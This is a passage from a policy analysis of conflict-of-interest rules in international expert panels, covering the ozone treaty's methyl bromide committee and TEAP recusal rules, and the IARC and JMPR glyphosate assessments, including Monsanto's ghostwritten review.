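The IPCC could disclose more without publishing every form. WHO prints summaries of significant interests in its reports, and the Royal Society let members of the public read declarations by appointment. The IPCC could at least publish how many authors' forms each working group examined and how many authors stepped aside from part of a chapter. The committee's 2026 report gives neither number. The published chapter could also state that the engineer owns a patent on a capture process and took no part in comparing such processes, and her co-authors would know whether that was true.

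## Stepping aside: recusal and removal in the ozone treaty

The IPCC's policy offers recusal as one way to resolve a conflict but leaves the details to whoever handles the case. The ozone treaty's rules set out degrees of recusal, specify who can impose it on an unwilling member, and allow the panel to dismiss members. Governments adopted these rules in 2012, eight years after a dispute over methyl bromide led them to ask who sat on the committee for that chemical and what they stood to gain.

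### How the methyl bromide committee became deadlocked

Governments brought methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, under the Montreal Protocol in 1992. In 1997 they agreed that developed countries would stop using it in 2005 and developing countries in 2015, apart from exempted uses. The United States, whose strawberry and tomato growers relied on the gas, pushed to exempt "critical" uses.

Gareau (2010) points out in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that the exemption for methyl bromide was much easier to get than the one for CFCs. To go on using CFCs, a country had to show that the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, the first test was whether going without it would cause a significant market disruption, and each government judged this for itself.

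The committee had quarrelled from the start. In 1994 it had 65 members, including methyl bromide producers that had no substitute to sell. Gareau, drawing on Parson's history of the ozone regime, reports that manufacturers and many users fought for a finding that no alternatives existed, and that accusations of bad faith were common. A year later, most members thought the world could halve production by 2001. Of the rest, some thought it could stop production entirely, and others thought it could cut production by only a few percent.

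In 2003 the committee began assessing the first requests for critical uses. It had to judge whether alternatives were economically feasible, but governments had never agreed on what that meant. According to UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004), they considered a threshold of $24 per kilogram, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, but accepted neither the figure nor the approach. No conflict-of-interest rule could have solved this problem, because two disinterested economists could have given different answers.

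Accounts differ on what the committee concluded. Kohler writes in *Balancing Expertise* (2019) that it declined to rule on countries' claims that they lacked alternatives, and that this is why the parties could not agree on exemptions in Nairobi that November. Gareau writes that the committee found alternatives viable for all strawberry and tomato production. Both may be partly right, because a committee can conclude that a treatment works on strawberries without knowing whether particular farms in California could afford it.

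According to Gareau, American growers feared losing sales to foreign competitors such as China. Economists at the University of California, Davis, funded by the California Strawberry Commission, estimated that a cut in methyl bromide would hurt some American growers and help competing regions. Other economists found that the phase-out would benefit society as a whole. Both findings can be true, but the "market disruption" test gave more weight to the growers' losses. In Nairobi the American delegation warned that refusing its request could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported international cooperation. Gareau calls this a threat to leave the treaty, but the passage he quotes does not say that the United States would leave.

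The United States also complained about procedure. The committee relied on standard presumptions, for example about covering treated soil with nearly gas-tight film or fumigating strips instead of whole fields. According to UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004), the American delegation wanted the committee to disclose these presumptions and explain why it thought them feasible. The request was reasonable, because a grower who gets less gas because of an unstated assumption has a fair grievance, whatever the experts' interests.

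The parties met again in Montreal in March 2004 for the treaty's first extraordinary meeting. By then the committee had recommended most of the exemptions. Kohler reports that one member who objected set up a table outside the meeting room with melons, pistachios, dates and vegetables grown without methyl bromide. The parties granted exemptions for one year. Gareau puts the American share for 2005 at almost 10,000 tonnes, nearly half the world total. The parties also ordered a review of the committee's procedures, membership and conflict-of-interest forms.

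### Who the 39 members were

UNEP's background note for the review lists the committee's 39 members. Twenty-one worked for governments, mostly as researchers. Seven were consultants and five were academics. Two came from fumigation companies and one from a Japanese fumigation association. The other three worked for UN agencies or a Colombian company. Twelve of the 39 were from developing countries.

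Gareau argues that ties to the methyl bromide industry caused much of the committee's disagreement. The ozone panel had worked well with companies that wanted substitutes for CFCs and halons, but methyl bromide producers had nothing to gain from finding a substitute for their product. He cites Parson's report that the leaders of the process met the kind of obstruction they had once expected from CFC producers.

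The argument fits the 1990s better than 2004. UNEP's list does not identify anyone as an employee of a methyl bromide producer, although some consultants may have had producers as clients. By then, the most visible interest was the US government's. Five members worked for its Environmental Protection Agency or Department of Agriculture while it was asking for the largest exemption. Their advice may have been impartial, but growers in a competing country would have had reason to wonder whether it was.

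### Leaving the room or staying silent

The committee already had a recusal procedure for critical uses. Besides making the annual declaration that all TEAP bodies required, members listed their interests in each application on a form. They chose from 13 types of interest, including employment by the applicant, payment for advice on the application, patent royalties, and work for a company that promoted an alternative. The committee's co-chairs checked each entry and wrote down what the member had to do.

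A member with a serious interest left the room and did not comment at any time. A member with a lesser interest stayed but spoke only to answer technical questions. Everyone else took part fully. According to UNEP, anyone who had helped to develop a nomination, or had a financial or professional interest in the result, had to stay out of all discussion of that nomination.

Because the procedure handled one application at a time, an adviser to strawberry growers might leave the room for her clients' application and then return to help settle how much gas strawberry fields need in general. That figure could affect her clients as much as any decision on their own application.

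Several governments proposed rule changes aimed at the interests that worried them. Australia and Poland wanted employees of a nominating government to speak only when asked, even if they had not worked on the nomination. The United States wanted the same limit for anyone who worked for an interest that an exemption could harm, which could have covered a foreign strawberry grower as well as a maker of substitutes. The United States also proposed limits on members who advised their governments on negotiating positions, which might have affected some of its own officials.

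Canada's proposal would have given the parties alone the power to suspend a member. If a co-chair thought that a member had a conflict, TEAP's chair could have consulted the officers of the Montreal Protocol and recommended a suspension. This would have protected experts from hostile colleagues. But the parties usually meet once a year, so a member with a conflict could have helped to finish a whole round of recommendations before the parties acted.

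In November 2004 the parties adopted detailed new procedures, which appear in UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*. The committee had to explain any cut it proposed, cite evidence that alternatives worked in similar circumstances and submit its standard presumptions to the parties for approval every year. If the committee wanted to reject or reduce a government's request, that government could send more information and get a second assessment. The parties also wanted the committee to have a better balance of members from developed and developing countries, and to include people with practical experience of replacing methyl bromide.

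On conflicts of interest, they agreed only that members should declare their interests on a form to be settled later, and that the subject needed "further deliberations". The nominating governments therefore got much better explanations but no decision on who should step aside.

### What members must declare under the 2012 rules

UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8* sets out the conflict-of-interest rules the parties adopted in 2012 for TEAP, its committees and its temporary task forces. Members must agree in writing to follow them. Each year, members declare their interests and who pays for their participation, and they have 30 days to report any material change.

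The decision gives examples of what to declare:

- paid research, grants or fellowships related to a proposed use of an ozone-depleting chemical or an alternative to it;
- a patent or other proprietary interest in a substance, technology or process under review;
- shares or bonds in an organisation with an interest in the work, except through funds whose holdings the expert does not choose;
- jobs, consultancies, directorships and other positions in such organisations, paid or unpaid;
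- advice to a government on significant issues under the Protocol, or work on its policy positions for a meeting.

The list sets no minimum value, so experts should declare even a few shares in a refrigerant company on the form. They do not have to state amounts, however, so a reader cannot tell a small holding from a large one.

As at the IPCC, only current interests count, and a strong opinion is not a conflict. The 2012 code also made the rules on conduct stricter. The earlier code barred members from helping outsiders in their dealings with the panel if this led to preferential treatment. Members now may not represent or assist any outside interest in such dealings, even if no preferential treatment results.

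### Keeping a client's secret

A consultant may have promised a client not to reveal that they work together. The rules allow members to withhold details if disclosing them would seriously harm the confidentiality of commercial, industrial or government information. Members can also do so to protect national security, court cases or future rights to an invention. Governments considered two broader grounds, international relations and personal confidentiality, in UNEP's *Draft decision on the terms of reference, code of conduct* (2012), but left them out of the final text.

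A member who withholds information must say so on the form and then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. A member who discloses a client instead may still be able to take part in some of the work, so a consultant has a good reason to ask the client for permission to name it.

The panel cannot easily tell which topics are "related" to an interest it does not know about. If a consultant secretly advises a company on a new refrigerant, her co-chairs cannot tell whether she should miss the discussion of supermarket freezers, heat pumps or both. The standard declaration form asks such members to exclude themselves, so the rule depends heavily on their honesty. It would be easier to enforce if a trusted official saw the contract and told the co-chairs only which topics it affected.

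### Three degrees of recusal

When a member discloses a conflict, the decision allows three kinds of recusal. The panel can exclude the member from both discussions and decisions on a defined area of work. It can let the member join the discussions but not the decisions. Or it can limit participation in some other way that suits the case, perhaps by accepting written comments on one chapter.

The middle option, which lets an expert join the discussion but not the final decision, has less effect on a panel that works by consensus than on one that votes. Members of a consensus panel reach most of their conclusions by talking until nobody objects. An expert who stays out of only the final decision can no longer block the text, but she loses little influence because she may already have persuaded everyone else.

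Even a fully recused member may answer the panel's questions. This is more lenient than the methyl bromide committee's earlier practice, under which members with the most serious interests did not comment at all. Allowing answers helps when only the recused member knows why a test failed. But a question such as "Would this substitute work in hot countries?" could lead the member to argue the whole case again.

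TEAP does not admit observers, so no outsider can notice when a recused member's answer turns into advocacy. A panel could reduce that risk by sending factual questions in writing and keeping the answers with the evidence for the report. Members who withheld information may not have the same chance to respond, because the provision on answering questions refers only to recused members and the decision defines recusal as a response to a conflict of interest.

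### From a quiet word to a vote

If a TEAP member advises a refrigerant manufacturer and refuses to step aside from a report on its products, the co-chairs must first try to settle the matter with the member. The party that nominated the member can join the discussion where appropriate.

Any of them can consult an advisory body made up of the two co-chairs of the parties' working group and the president of the Bureau, the group of officers for the parties' annual meeting. These three give confidential advice but do not decide the case. If the talks fail, TEAP can ask the head of the Ozone Secretariat to choose an outside mediator with no current tie to the people, bodies or issues involved.

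The 2012 draft would have made the advice more independent by using three specialists in conflicts of interest and ethics, none of them a current or former member of TEAP or its committees. The draft included a question about what this would cost. The final version uses people who already hold office under the treaty and gives them no extra money for travel. They are outside the panel but come from governments, which is awkward if a dispute concerns an expert's ties to a government. Under the draft, the head of the secretariat would also have chosen a mediator whenever talks reached an impasse, whereas the final rules leave it to TEAP to ask for one.

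If nothing else works, TEAP can recuse the member by a three-quarters majority, not counting them. On a panel of 20, recusal therefore takes 15 of the other 19 votes. Dismissal takes two-thirds of the panel, or 14 of 20 votes.

| Members of TEAP | Votes needed for recusal | Votes needed for dismissal | Colleagues who can block recusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
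| 22 | 16 | 15 | 6 |

Recusal from one topic takes one more vote than dismissal, which is hard to justify. If 14 members of a 20-member panel thought that an adviser should miss the discussion of refrigerants, they could not require it, but they could dismiss the adviser from the panel. They might hesitate to do so, because dismissal would offend the nominating government, and a dismissed member can appeal to the next meeting of the parties. The threat of dismissal could still persuade an adviser to accept recusal. A simple majority for recusal, with the same right of appeal, would make more sense.

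The rules are different for ordinary members of the technical options committees. A committee's co-chairs can recuse a member without a vote, and the member can appeal to TEAP. The wording suggests that the recusal then stands only if three-quarters of TEAP supports it. On a panel of 20, six members could overturn the co-chairs' decision. The rules do not cover disagreements between co-chairs, although the 2012 draft would have sent tied cases to TEAP.

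### What two declarations reveal

TEAP's declarations are public, unlike the IPCC's. Natarajan Rajendran, who co-chairs the refrigeration committee, is a consultant with nearly 40 years in the refrigeration and air-conditioning industry. Rajendran's January 2026 declaration, in UNEP's *Refrigeration TOC Members*, lists work for, among other clients, an American national laboratory and the fund that helps developing countries comply with the Protocol. Rajendran also sits on the task force that estimates how much money the fund needs. Two industry groups, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy and the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute, pay for Rajendran's travel for TEAP.

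Rajendran's 2025 declaration, on the Ozone Secretariat's page for that year, also lists the refrigerant maker Chemours as a client. Chemours does not appear in the 2026 declaration. The work most likely ended, in which case Rajendran had no duty to list it, but the public cannot tell when it ended, what it concerned, how much Chemours paid or whether either side expects to resume it. A rule covering the previous four years, like the one on WHO's form, would have kept Chemours on the list.

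The second declaration is from Yu Bohong, a member of the fire suppression committee and general manager of Shanghai Waysmos, which makes fire-extinguishing agents. In UNEP's *Fire Suppression TOC Members*, Yu declares a small shareholding in the company and patents on making hydrofluorocarbons, a family of chemicals that the treaty now restricts. Shanghai Waysmos also pays part of the cost of Yu's participation.

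This declaration is candid, and a competitor could check much of it, but it does not identify the patents or state the size of the shareholding. More importantly, neither Yu's form nor Rajendran's has a space to record whether the co-chairs saw a conflict and what they did about it. A reader cannot tell whether Yu stepped aside from every discussion of hydrofluorocarbons or from none. The methyl bromide committee's 2004 form did record the action taken, but the co-chairs kept the form private.

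The answers also vary in quality. Daniel Verdonik, who co-chairs the fire suppression committee, receives some of his funding through an industry coalition and names recent contributors to it, including Chemours and ConocoPhillips Alaska. Rajendran names the two industry groups but not the companies behind them. Jitendra Bhambure, a consultant on the refrigeration committee, declares shares in Blue Star and Voltas, two Indian air-conditioning companies. He adds that the holdings have no influence on decisions, though that is for the co-chairs to judge.

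Some forms also go out of date. In 2026 the Ozone Secretariat's page of TEAP members still displayed a declaration that had expired at the end of 2025. It came from one of the panel's three co-chairs, who would handle other members' conflicts. She may have signed a new one, but the public could not see a current declaration from her.

### Colleagues as judges

A member's colleagues make almost every decision about that member's conflicts of interest. Committee co-chairs appoint the members of their committees, so a co-chair who recuses an expert may have to admit that the appointment created a problem. The co-chairs also sit on TEAP, where they may later need that expert's help with a report. These relationships make a quiet agreement more likely than a vote, which is often good, but they also make it easier to overlook a conflict that an outsider would find obvious.

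Some of the panel members who judge recusals have commercial ties themselves, which adds to the concern. The Ozone Secretariat's 2025 page lists 22 TEAP members. Four worked for companies: Collins Aerospace, AGC, Jensen Hughes and Trane Technologies. A fifth volunteered for a Chinese association that represents producers of fluorinated chemicals. There is no reason to assume that these five would vote together, since a chemical producer and an air-conditioning company can want different things from a report on refrigerants. But if the whole industry had wanted to keep a member, the five would have needed only one more vote, because six colleagues can block a recusal on a panel of 22.

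As at the IPCC, colleagues may spot technical connections that outsiders would miss, but outside judges could ask those colleagues for the facts. The parties chose not to let even their advisory body decide.

Payment for travel is another weak point, and the parties could fix it without judging anyone. UNEP's 2004 note explains that experts from developed countries normally rely on their governments, organisations or companies to pay for meetings. For one meeting of the methyl bromide committee in February 2004, the treaty's trust fund paid the costs of most members, including those from developed countries. Doing this routinely would end a direct dependence on industry groups, although members would still have their jobs and clients.

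There seems to be little money for such a change. The head of the Ozone Secretariat warned that, on present trends, the trust fund would fall below its required reserves by 2031, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

The parties have been considering how to reorganise TEAP and its committees. They postponed the subject at their November 2025 meeting and discussed options again in July 2026. Members' declarations for 2026 still refer to the 2012 guidelines. Whatever structure the parties choose, they could easily improve the forms by adding a line where the co-chairs state which work, if any, the member has stepped aside from. Colleagues would still decide when a member should step aside, but governments and competitors could see the decision and object.

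## Which evidence counts: two UN-linked panels on glyphosate

A panel can exclude every member with a conflict of interest from its discussions and still depend on industry evidence, because pesticide makers normally pay for the animal tests that governments require before they approve a product. A university toxicologist with no company ties may therefore spend most of her time on a panel reading company studies. Two UN-linked expert panels dealt with this problem differently when they assessed glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

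The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which is part of WHO, brought 17 experts from 11 countries to Lyon in March 2015. They classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), whose advice governments use to set limits for pesticides in food, found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through the diet.

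### Hazard and risk

IARC assesses hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while JMPR assesses risk, which is how likely harm is at the amounts people eat. IARC (2015) explained that its classification indicates how strong the evidence is that glyphosate can cause cancer. A person's chance of getting cancer also depends on the type and extent of exposure.

In one disputed mouse study, the most heavily dosed animals ate 4,841 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight every day. JMPR's acceptable daily intake for people is at most 1 milligram per kilogram. A scientist could consistently believe that glyphosate causes tumours in mice at the higher dose and that the residues in bread are harmless. JMPR came close to that position in its report, published by FAO, where it could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice.

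The panels also considered different groups of people. IARC's human evidence came mainly from farmers and others who handle pesticides and absorb them largely through the skin. JMPR was concerned with people who eat treated crops, so farm workers can learn little about the safety of spraying from its conclusion.

But the distinction does not fully explain the disagreement, because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) addressed the same question as IARC and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In late 2015, EFSA called glyphosate "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans", according to Reuters' *Scientists take sides* (2016).

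IARC and JMPR also disagreed about whether glyphosate damages genetic material (genotoxicity). IARC found strong evidence that it does, while JMPR thought this unlikely at the amounts people eat. Regulators often assume that a chemical that causes cancer by damaging DNA has no completely safe dose, so JMPR could hardly have set an acceptable daily intake if it had fully shared IARC's view.

Part of this disagreement came from how the panels weighed the experiments. IARC considered all the published genotoxicity studies. WHO's *Food safety* (2016) explains that JMPR gave more weight to studies in which live mammals swallowed the chemical, and less to other routes of exposure and to distantly related species such as caimans. That approach suits a panel concerned with food, but is less suited to assessing what happens when the herbicide gets on a farmer's skin.

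### Published and unpublished studies

IARC uses only data that outside scientists can obtain and check. For glyphosate, its experts considered about 1,000 publications and other sources and cited 269. JMPR also uses companies' unpublished studies. It issued a public call for data in October 2015, seven months before it met.

Panels have good reason to read company studies. These usually follow standard test protocols, and few universities could afford to repeat them. An EFSA spokesman told Reuters that it was "irrelevant" who had sponsored a study if it was well designed, carried out and reported. But even a well-run study can mislead a panel if the company has held back others with different results.

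IARC's rule also has a drawback. IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017) acknowledges that the experts left out some industry studies of cancer in animals because only summary tables were available, in online supplements to published articles. The tables lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment. The decision was consistent with the rule, but it meant that IARC judged the animal evidence without some of the experiments that regulators had used.

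The rule still allowed IARC to use the disputed mouse study, which was Monsanto's own, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had made its reviews of the study public. Both panels therefore relied on company experiments, but outsiders had a better chance of checking the ones IARC used.

### How to read five tumours

Guyton, Loomis and colleagues (2015) summarised IARC's findings in *Carcinogenicity of tetrachlorvinphos, parathion, malathion, diazinon, and glyphosate*. They reported that a rare kidney tumour became more common in male mice as the glyphosate dose rose, in a study that scientists had been arguing about for 30 years.

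*A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (Sorahan, Williams and colleagues, 2016) recounts how the EPA's assessment changed between 1985 and 1991. In 1985 the EPA found limited evidence of a link to cancer and classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen. A consulting pathologist then re-examined the kidney slides, and a group of five pathologists unanimously concluded that glyphosate had not caused the tumours. In 1986 the EPA's scientific advisers found the data inconclusive and asked for another study. After a new experiment on rats, the EPA concluded in 1991 that the evidence indicated glyphosate did not cause cancer.

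After the re-examination, the count of male mice with kidney tumours stood as follows:

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Mice with a kidney tumour |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 49 |
| 157 | 0 of 49 |
| 814 | 1 of 50 |
| 4,841 | 3 of 50 |

One test compares the highest dose with no dose. If glyphosate had no effect, chance alone would put at least three of those four tumours in the high-dose group about one time in three, so the difference is unremarkable. Another test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. Chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong only about 3 times in 100, and scientists often call a result statistically significant if that figure is below 5 in 100. Two honest toxicologists could therefore disagree about whether the same five tumours are a significant result.

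IARC's experts relied on trends, and gave them more weight because untreated animals very rarely develop this kind of tumour. Sorahan and colleagues replied that the tumours did not appear consistently across studies and that the animals lacked the tissue changes that normally precede cancer. The highest dose was also nearly five times the recommended limit for such tests. Anyone who checks many types of tumour in many studies will find a few significant trends by chance.

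These are serious arguments, but Monsanto paid for them. It commissioned the consultancy Intertek to assemble the expert panels behind the 2016 review. One of the panellists, Tom Sorahan, had attended IARC's meeting as Monsanto's observer. Readers have good reason to check the panellists' claims against the data, but the source of funding does not determine which statistical test is right.

Experts could also disagree about the studies of people. The US Agricultural Health Study, which covers more than 50,000 farmers and pesticide applicators, had found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. IARC's experts thought the study had not followed people for long enough. They combined it with smaller studies that compared patients with healthy people and found a statistically significant association, but still called the human evidence "limited". A longer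 follow-up, published in 2017, again found no link, which weakens IARC's objection.

### Pure glyphosate and Roundup

Farmers spray commercial products that contain surfactants as well as glyphosate. Surfactants help glyphosate get into leaves, and they might be harmful themselves. If they are, IARC and the regulators could both be right, IARC about farmers who use Roundup and the regulators about glyphosate alone.

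IARC rejected this explanation. It based its finding of "sufficient" evidence in animals on studies of pure glyphosate, and it found strong evidence of genotoxicity for both the pure chemical and the products. JMPR's finding on genotoxicity also covered products given to mammals by mouth, according to ISAAA's *Glyphosate Unlikely Carcinogenic to Humans, Says Joint WHO/FAO Committee Report*. The difference between glyphosate and Roundup therefore explains little of the panels' disagreement. It matters more for the studies of farmers, which cannot separate the effects of individual ingredients.

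There is still a gap in the evidence on the products. In September 2026 the EPA and the US health department agreed to coordinate research on glyphosate and listed the toxicology of products and surfactants among the subjects needing more work, as Neeley (2026) reported in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*. By then Roundup had been on sale for 52 years. A panel that relies on manufacturers for its evidence will know most about what regulators have required those manufacturers to test.

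IARC and JMPR therefore contradict each other much less than they seem to. Glyphosate could cause cancer in some circumstances without posing a noticeable risk in food. The two panels still disagree about whether the animal tumours and signs of genetic damage are convincing, though IARC disagrees more sharply with EFSA than with JMPR. In 2017, IARC's governing council encouraged the agency to work out a standard procedure with WHO for communicating about hazards and risks (IARC 2018). Such a procedure could reduce the confusion, though not the scientific disagreement.

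### The case against JMPR's officers

JMPR's critics concentrated on two of its members. The day after WHO published the finding, the Guardian reported on their ties to the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a non-profit that brings together scientists from companies, universities and governments. *UN/WHO Panel In Conflict Of Interest Row Over Glyphosate Cancer Risk* (Neslen, 2016) reported that Alan Boobis, who chaired the meeting, was vice-president of ILSI Europe. Angelo Moretto was on the board of ILSI's Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI). In 2012 the ILSI group had taken $500,000 from Monsanto and $528,500 from CropLife International, a trade association for Monsanto and other pesticide makers.

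Neslen described Moretto as co-chair, but according to WHO, Boobis's co-chair was Dugald MacLachlan and Moretto was the rapporteur. That is still an influential job, because the rapporteur helped revise the drafts after each discussion. Greenpeace cited what appeared to be ILSI's list of major donors for 2012, whose contributions totaled $2.4 million. If the list is complete, Monsanto and CropLife supplied over 40% of the money.

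WHO replied that its experts were unpaid in their ILSI roles and held them because of their scientific standing. It pointed out that ILSI also receives government grants, and said that none of JMPR's experts led or co-led the institute. This last claim is hard to reconcile with Boobis's post unless ILSI Europe counts as a separate organisation.

JMPR's rules are strict about direct payments. All its members work for universities or national agencies. WHO excludes anyone who has consulted for industry on a chemical under review, or personally received industry research grants for work on it. An expert who managed a chemical's file for a national regulator may not take charge of the same file at JMPR. WHO may also exclude people for other economic ties that could undermine their neutrality, but it decided that no member had a conflict. It did not treat an unpaid post at an institute that depends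 on pesticide makers as a conflict.

WHO had published the members' names and biographies for comment before the meeting. As in 2009, it kept their declarations confidential, so the public could not see what Boobis and Moretto had declared.

EFSA was stricter and, according to Greenpeace, no longer allowed its panel members to work with ILSI. Yet EFSA had already reached a conclusion at least as favourable to glyphosate as JMPR's. This is probably the best evidence that the ILSI ties did not determine JMPR's finding, though it is not conclusive. Greenpeace reported that most of the scientists behind EFSA's assessment refused to be named, so outsiders could not check their ties. EFSA and JMPR had also both read the companies' studies, which could explain their similar results better than anyone's position at ILSI.

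### The case against IARC's specialist

IARC's critics focused on Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist. In 2014 he chaired the advisory meeting that put glyphosate on IARC's priority list. He attended the 2015 evaluation as an invited specialist, and that November he led 96 scientists in urging the EU to ignore EFSA's assessment. He received a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. He later worked as an expert witness for lawyers suing Monsanto.

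IARC disclosed the salary in a footnote to IARC's *List of Participants* (2015) and limited what he could do. It divides the people at its meetings into four classes, which IARC (2018) sets out in a chart:

| Class | Who belongs to it | What they may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working group members | Independent scientists | Write the reviews and decide the classification |
| Invited specialists | Experts with essential knowledge and a conflicting interest | Contribute knowledge, but not chair, draft text on cancer data or join the evaluation |
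| Agency representatives | Staff of national and international health agencies | Attend, but not draft text or join the evaluation |
| Observers | People from companies, campaign groups and universities, among others | Watch, but not draft text or join the evaluation |

The observers in 2015 included Sorahan, who attended for Monsanto, and an employee of the pesticide maker Cheminova. A third, from the glyphosate producer ADAMA, attended for the European pesticide industry's association. They agreed not to contact the experts before the meeting, lobby them at any time or offer them meals. IARC still asks observers not to lobby, and it warned in its *Preliminary List of Participants* (2026) that it would publicly reveal any attempt to influence its meeting that June.

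On Portier, IARC replied that invited specialists neither draft text nor take part in the evaluation. Portier told Reuters that his position had "the appearance of being a conflict of interest" but was not a real one, because his work for the campaign group did not concern pesticides. IARC did treat his tie to the group as a reason to restrict him, though whether ties to advocacy groups should count in the same way as ties to companies is a separate question.

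The restriction still let Portier share his views with the people who made the decision. More importantly, it applied only to the evaluation, and he had already helped choose glyphosate as a subject while IARC's website listed him as affiliated with the campaign group. His declaration could not include the work he later took on for lawyers.

IARC's system would probably have prevented the dispute about Moretto. For a 2018 meeting, IARC listed as invited specialists the co-chair of a HESI technical committee and an epidemiologist whom a plaintiff had hired as an expert witness in a talcum powder lawsuit (IARC 2018). JMPR's members elected Moretto as their rapporteur despite a similar tie to HESI.

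The dispute also strained relations between the agencies. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, dismissed the letter from the 96 scientists as "Facebook science" and invited IARC to a meeting to compare evidence. IARC declined because EFSA had not corrected what IARC considered false statements, and because it saw no basis for a private discussion. In October 2017 IARC also rejected a Reuters report that it had edited "non-carcinogenic" findings out of its glyphosate review.

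### Papers that Monsanto helped to write

Neither panel's rules for members covered papers that a company had written under other people's names. In April 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. The review concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people under normal use.

In 2017, lawsuits by people who blamed Roundup for their cancer made Monsanto's emails public. In February 2015, a month before IARC's meeting, a Monsanto employee had discussed how to produce a new scientific review cheaply. California Insider quotes the employee's suggestion that Monsanto should do the writing and outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

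Disclosure had little effect on the paper's use. Nestle (2025) cites an analysis by Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who found that most citations carried no warning even after the emails became public. Before the emails came out, the paper had supported Monsanto's later defence of glyphosate. In 2016, Gary Williams, Sorahan and colleagues listed Williams's own 2000 review alongside assessments by the EPA, WHO and the European Commission, where a reader could easily have taken it for another independent judgement. A second journal, Critical Reviews in Toxicology, later attached expressions of concern to articles Williams had co-written, because he and his co-authors had not fully disclosed the part played by Monsanto's employees and contractors.

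The first journal retracted the 2000 review in November 2025, ScienceAlert reported. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, wrote that the authors had based their conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and had ignored other long-term studies available at the time, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. The authors might also have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. Another reason for the retraction was that nobody could tell which parts Monsanto's employees had written (Nestle, 2026).

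Some toxicologists argued in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) that the journal should reinstate the paper. One of them, Colin Berry, had served on the panels that Monsanto commissioned after IARC's decision.

The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, because the experiments behind the review still exist and regulators can assess them directly. An EPA spokesman told The New Lede that the agency's new assessment would not rely on the paper (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). But the case does expose a weakness in a rule that allows only published evidence, because the 2000 review was public for years before anyone outside Monsanto and its collaborators could have known who had written it.

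### Where the agencies stand in 2026

IARC has not changed its classification, and JMPR has not withdrawn its 2016 finding. IARC's advisers considered glyphosate again in March 2024 and did not recommend a new evaluation for 2025–2029, because the evidence did not appear to support a different classification (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024, *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs*).

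In a large study published in 2025, researchers at the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer research centre, exposed rats to glyphosate in the womb and then in drinking water for two years. They reported more tumours of several kinds, including leukaemia, even at doses that the EU considers safe. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee considered the study on 8 September 2026 and again decided that glyphosate does not warrant classification as a carcinogen, Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. The EU's approval of glyphosate runs until December 2033.

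US government scientists disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA had concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer in people, but a federal court threw out that finding in 2022. The agency expects to finish a new assessment in early 2027. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) reports that researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) released three reviews in November 2026, finding strong evidence of cancer in animals and some positive associations in people. The center, which campaigns against pesticides, attributes the difference from the EPA mainly to how the researchers assessed existing studies. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) finds little support for a link in the same reviews. It also notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department includes the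 NIH, had argued for years that glyphosate is dangerous.

The US Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 for Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018. The case was about which authorities have jurisdiction, not whether glyphosate causes cancer (Maurin 2026, *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht*).

### What conflict rules could have prevented

Stricter rules for members could have spared both panels some of their trouble. If JMPR had a role like IARC's invited specialist, Boobis and Moretto could have answered questions without chairing the meeting or revising its drafts. If WHO had published their declarations in advance, critics could have raised their positions at ILSI before the meeting. IARC could have asked someone not paid by a campaign group to chair its 2014 priority meeting. Both panels could also ask experts not to work for either side in lawsuits over the same chemical for a few years after serving,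 although some good experts would probably refuse those terms.

None of these rules would have changed the evidence JMPR had to review, because experts with no ties to Monsanto would have received the same company studies. Members' declarations would not have revealed the ghostwriting either, because members declare only their own interests, not those of everyone whose papers the panel reads.

A panel needs separate rules for its evidence. It could require companies to register experiments before they start, so that it would know if a result was missing. It could also ask who designed, paid for and wrote each important study, and request the raw data. Independent laboratories should face the same demands. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, needed the raw data from the Ramazzini study to analyse the results in detail. EFSA (2026) published its questions to the Ramazzini Institute and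 the answers, but withheld some passages at the Ramazzini Institute's request.

Experts with full access to the data could still disagree, as the mouse tumours show. A panel could reduce this disagreement by deciding, before it sees the results, which statistical tests to use and how much weight to give tumours that appear only at very high doses. Its members would then find it harder to choose the test that gives the answer they prefer, whether or not they have interests to declare.

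## Handling confidential business information

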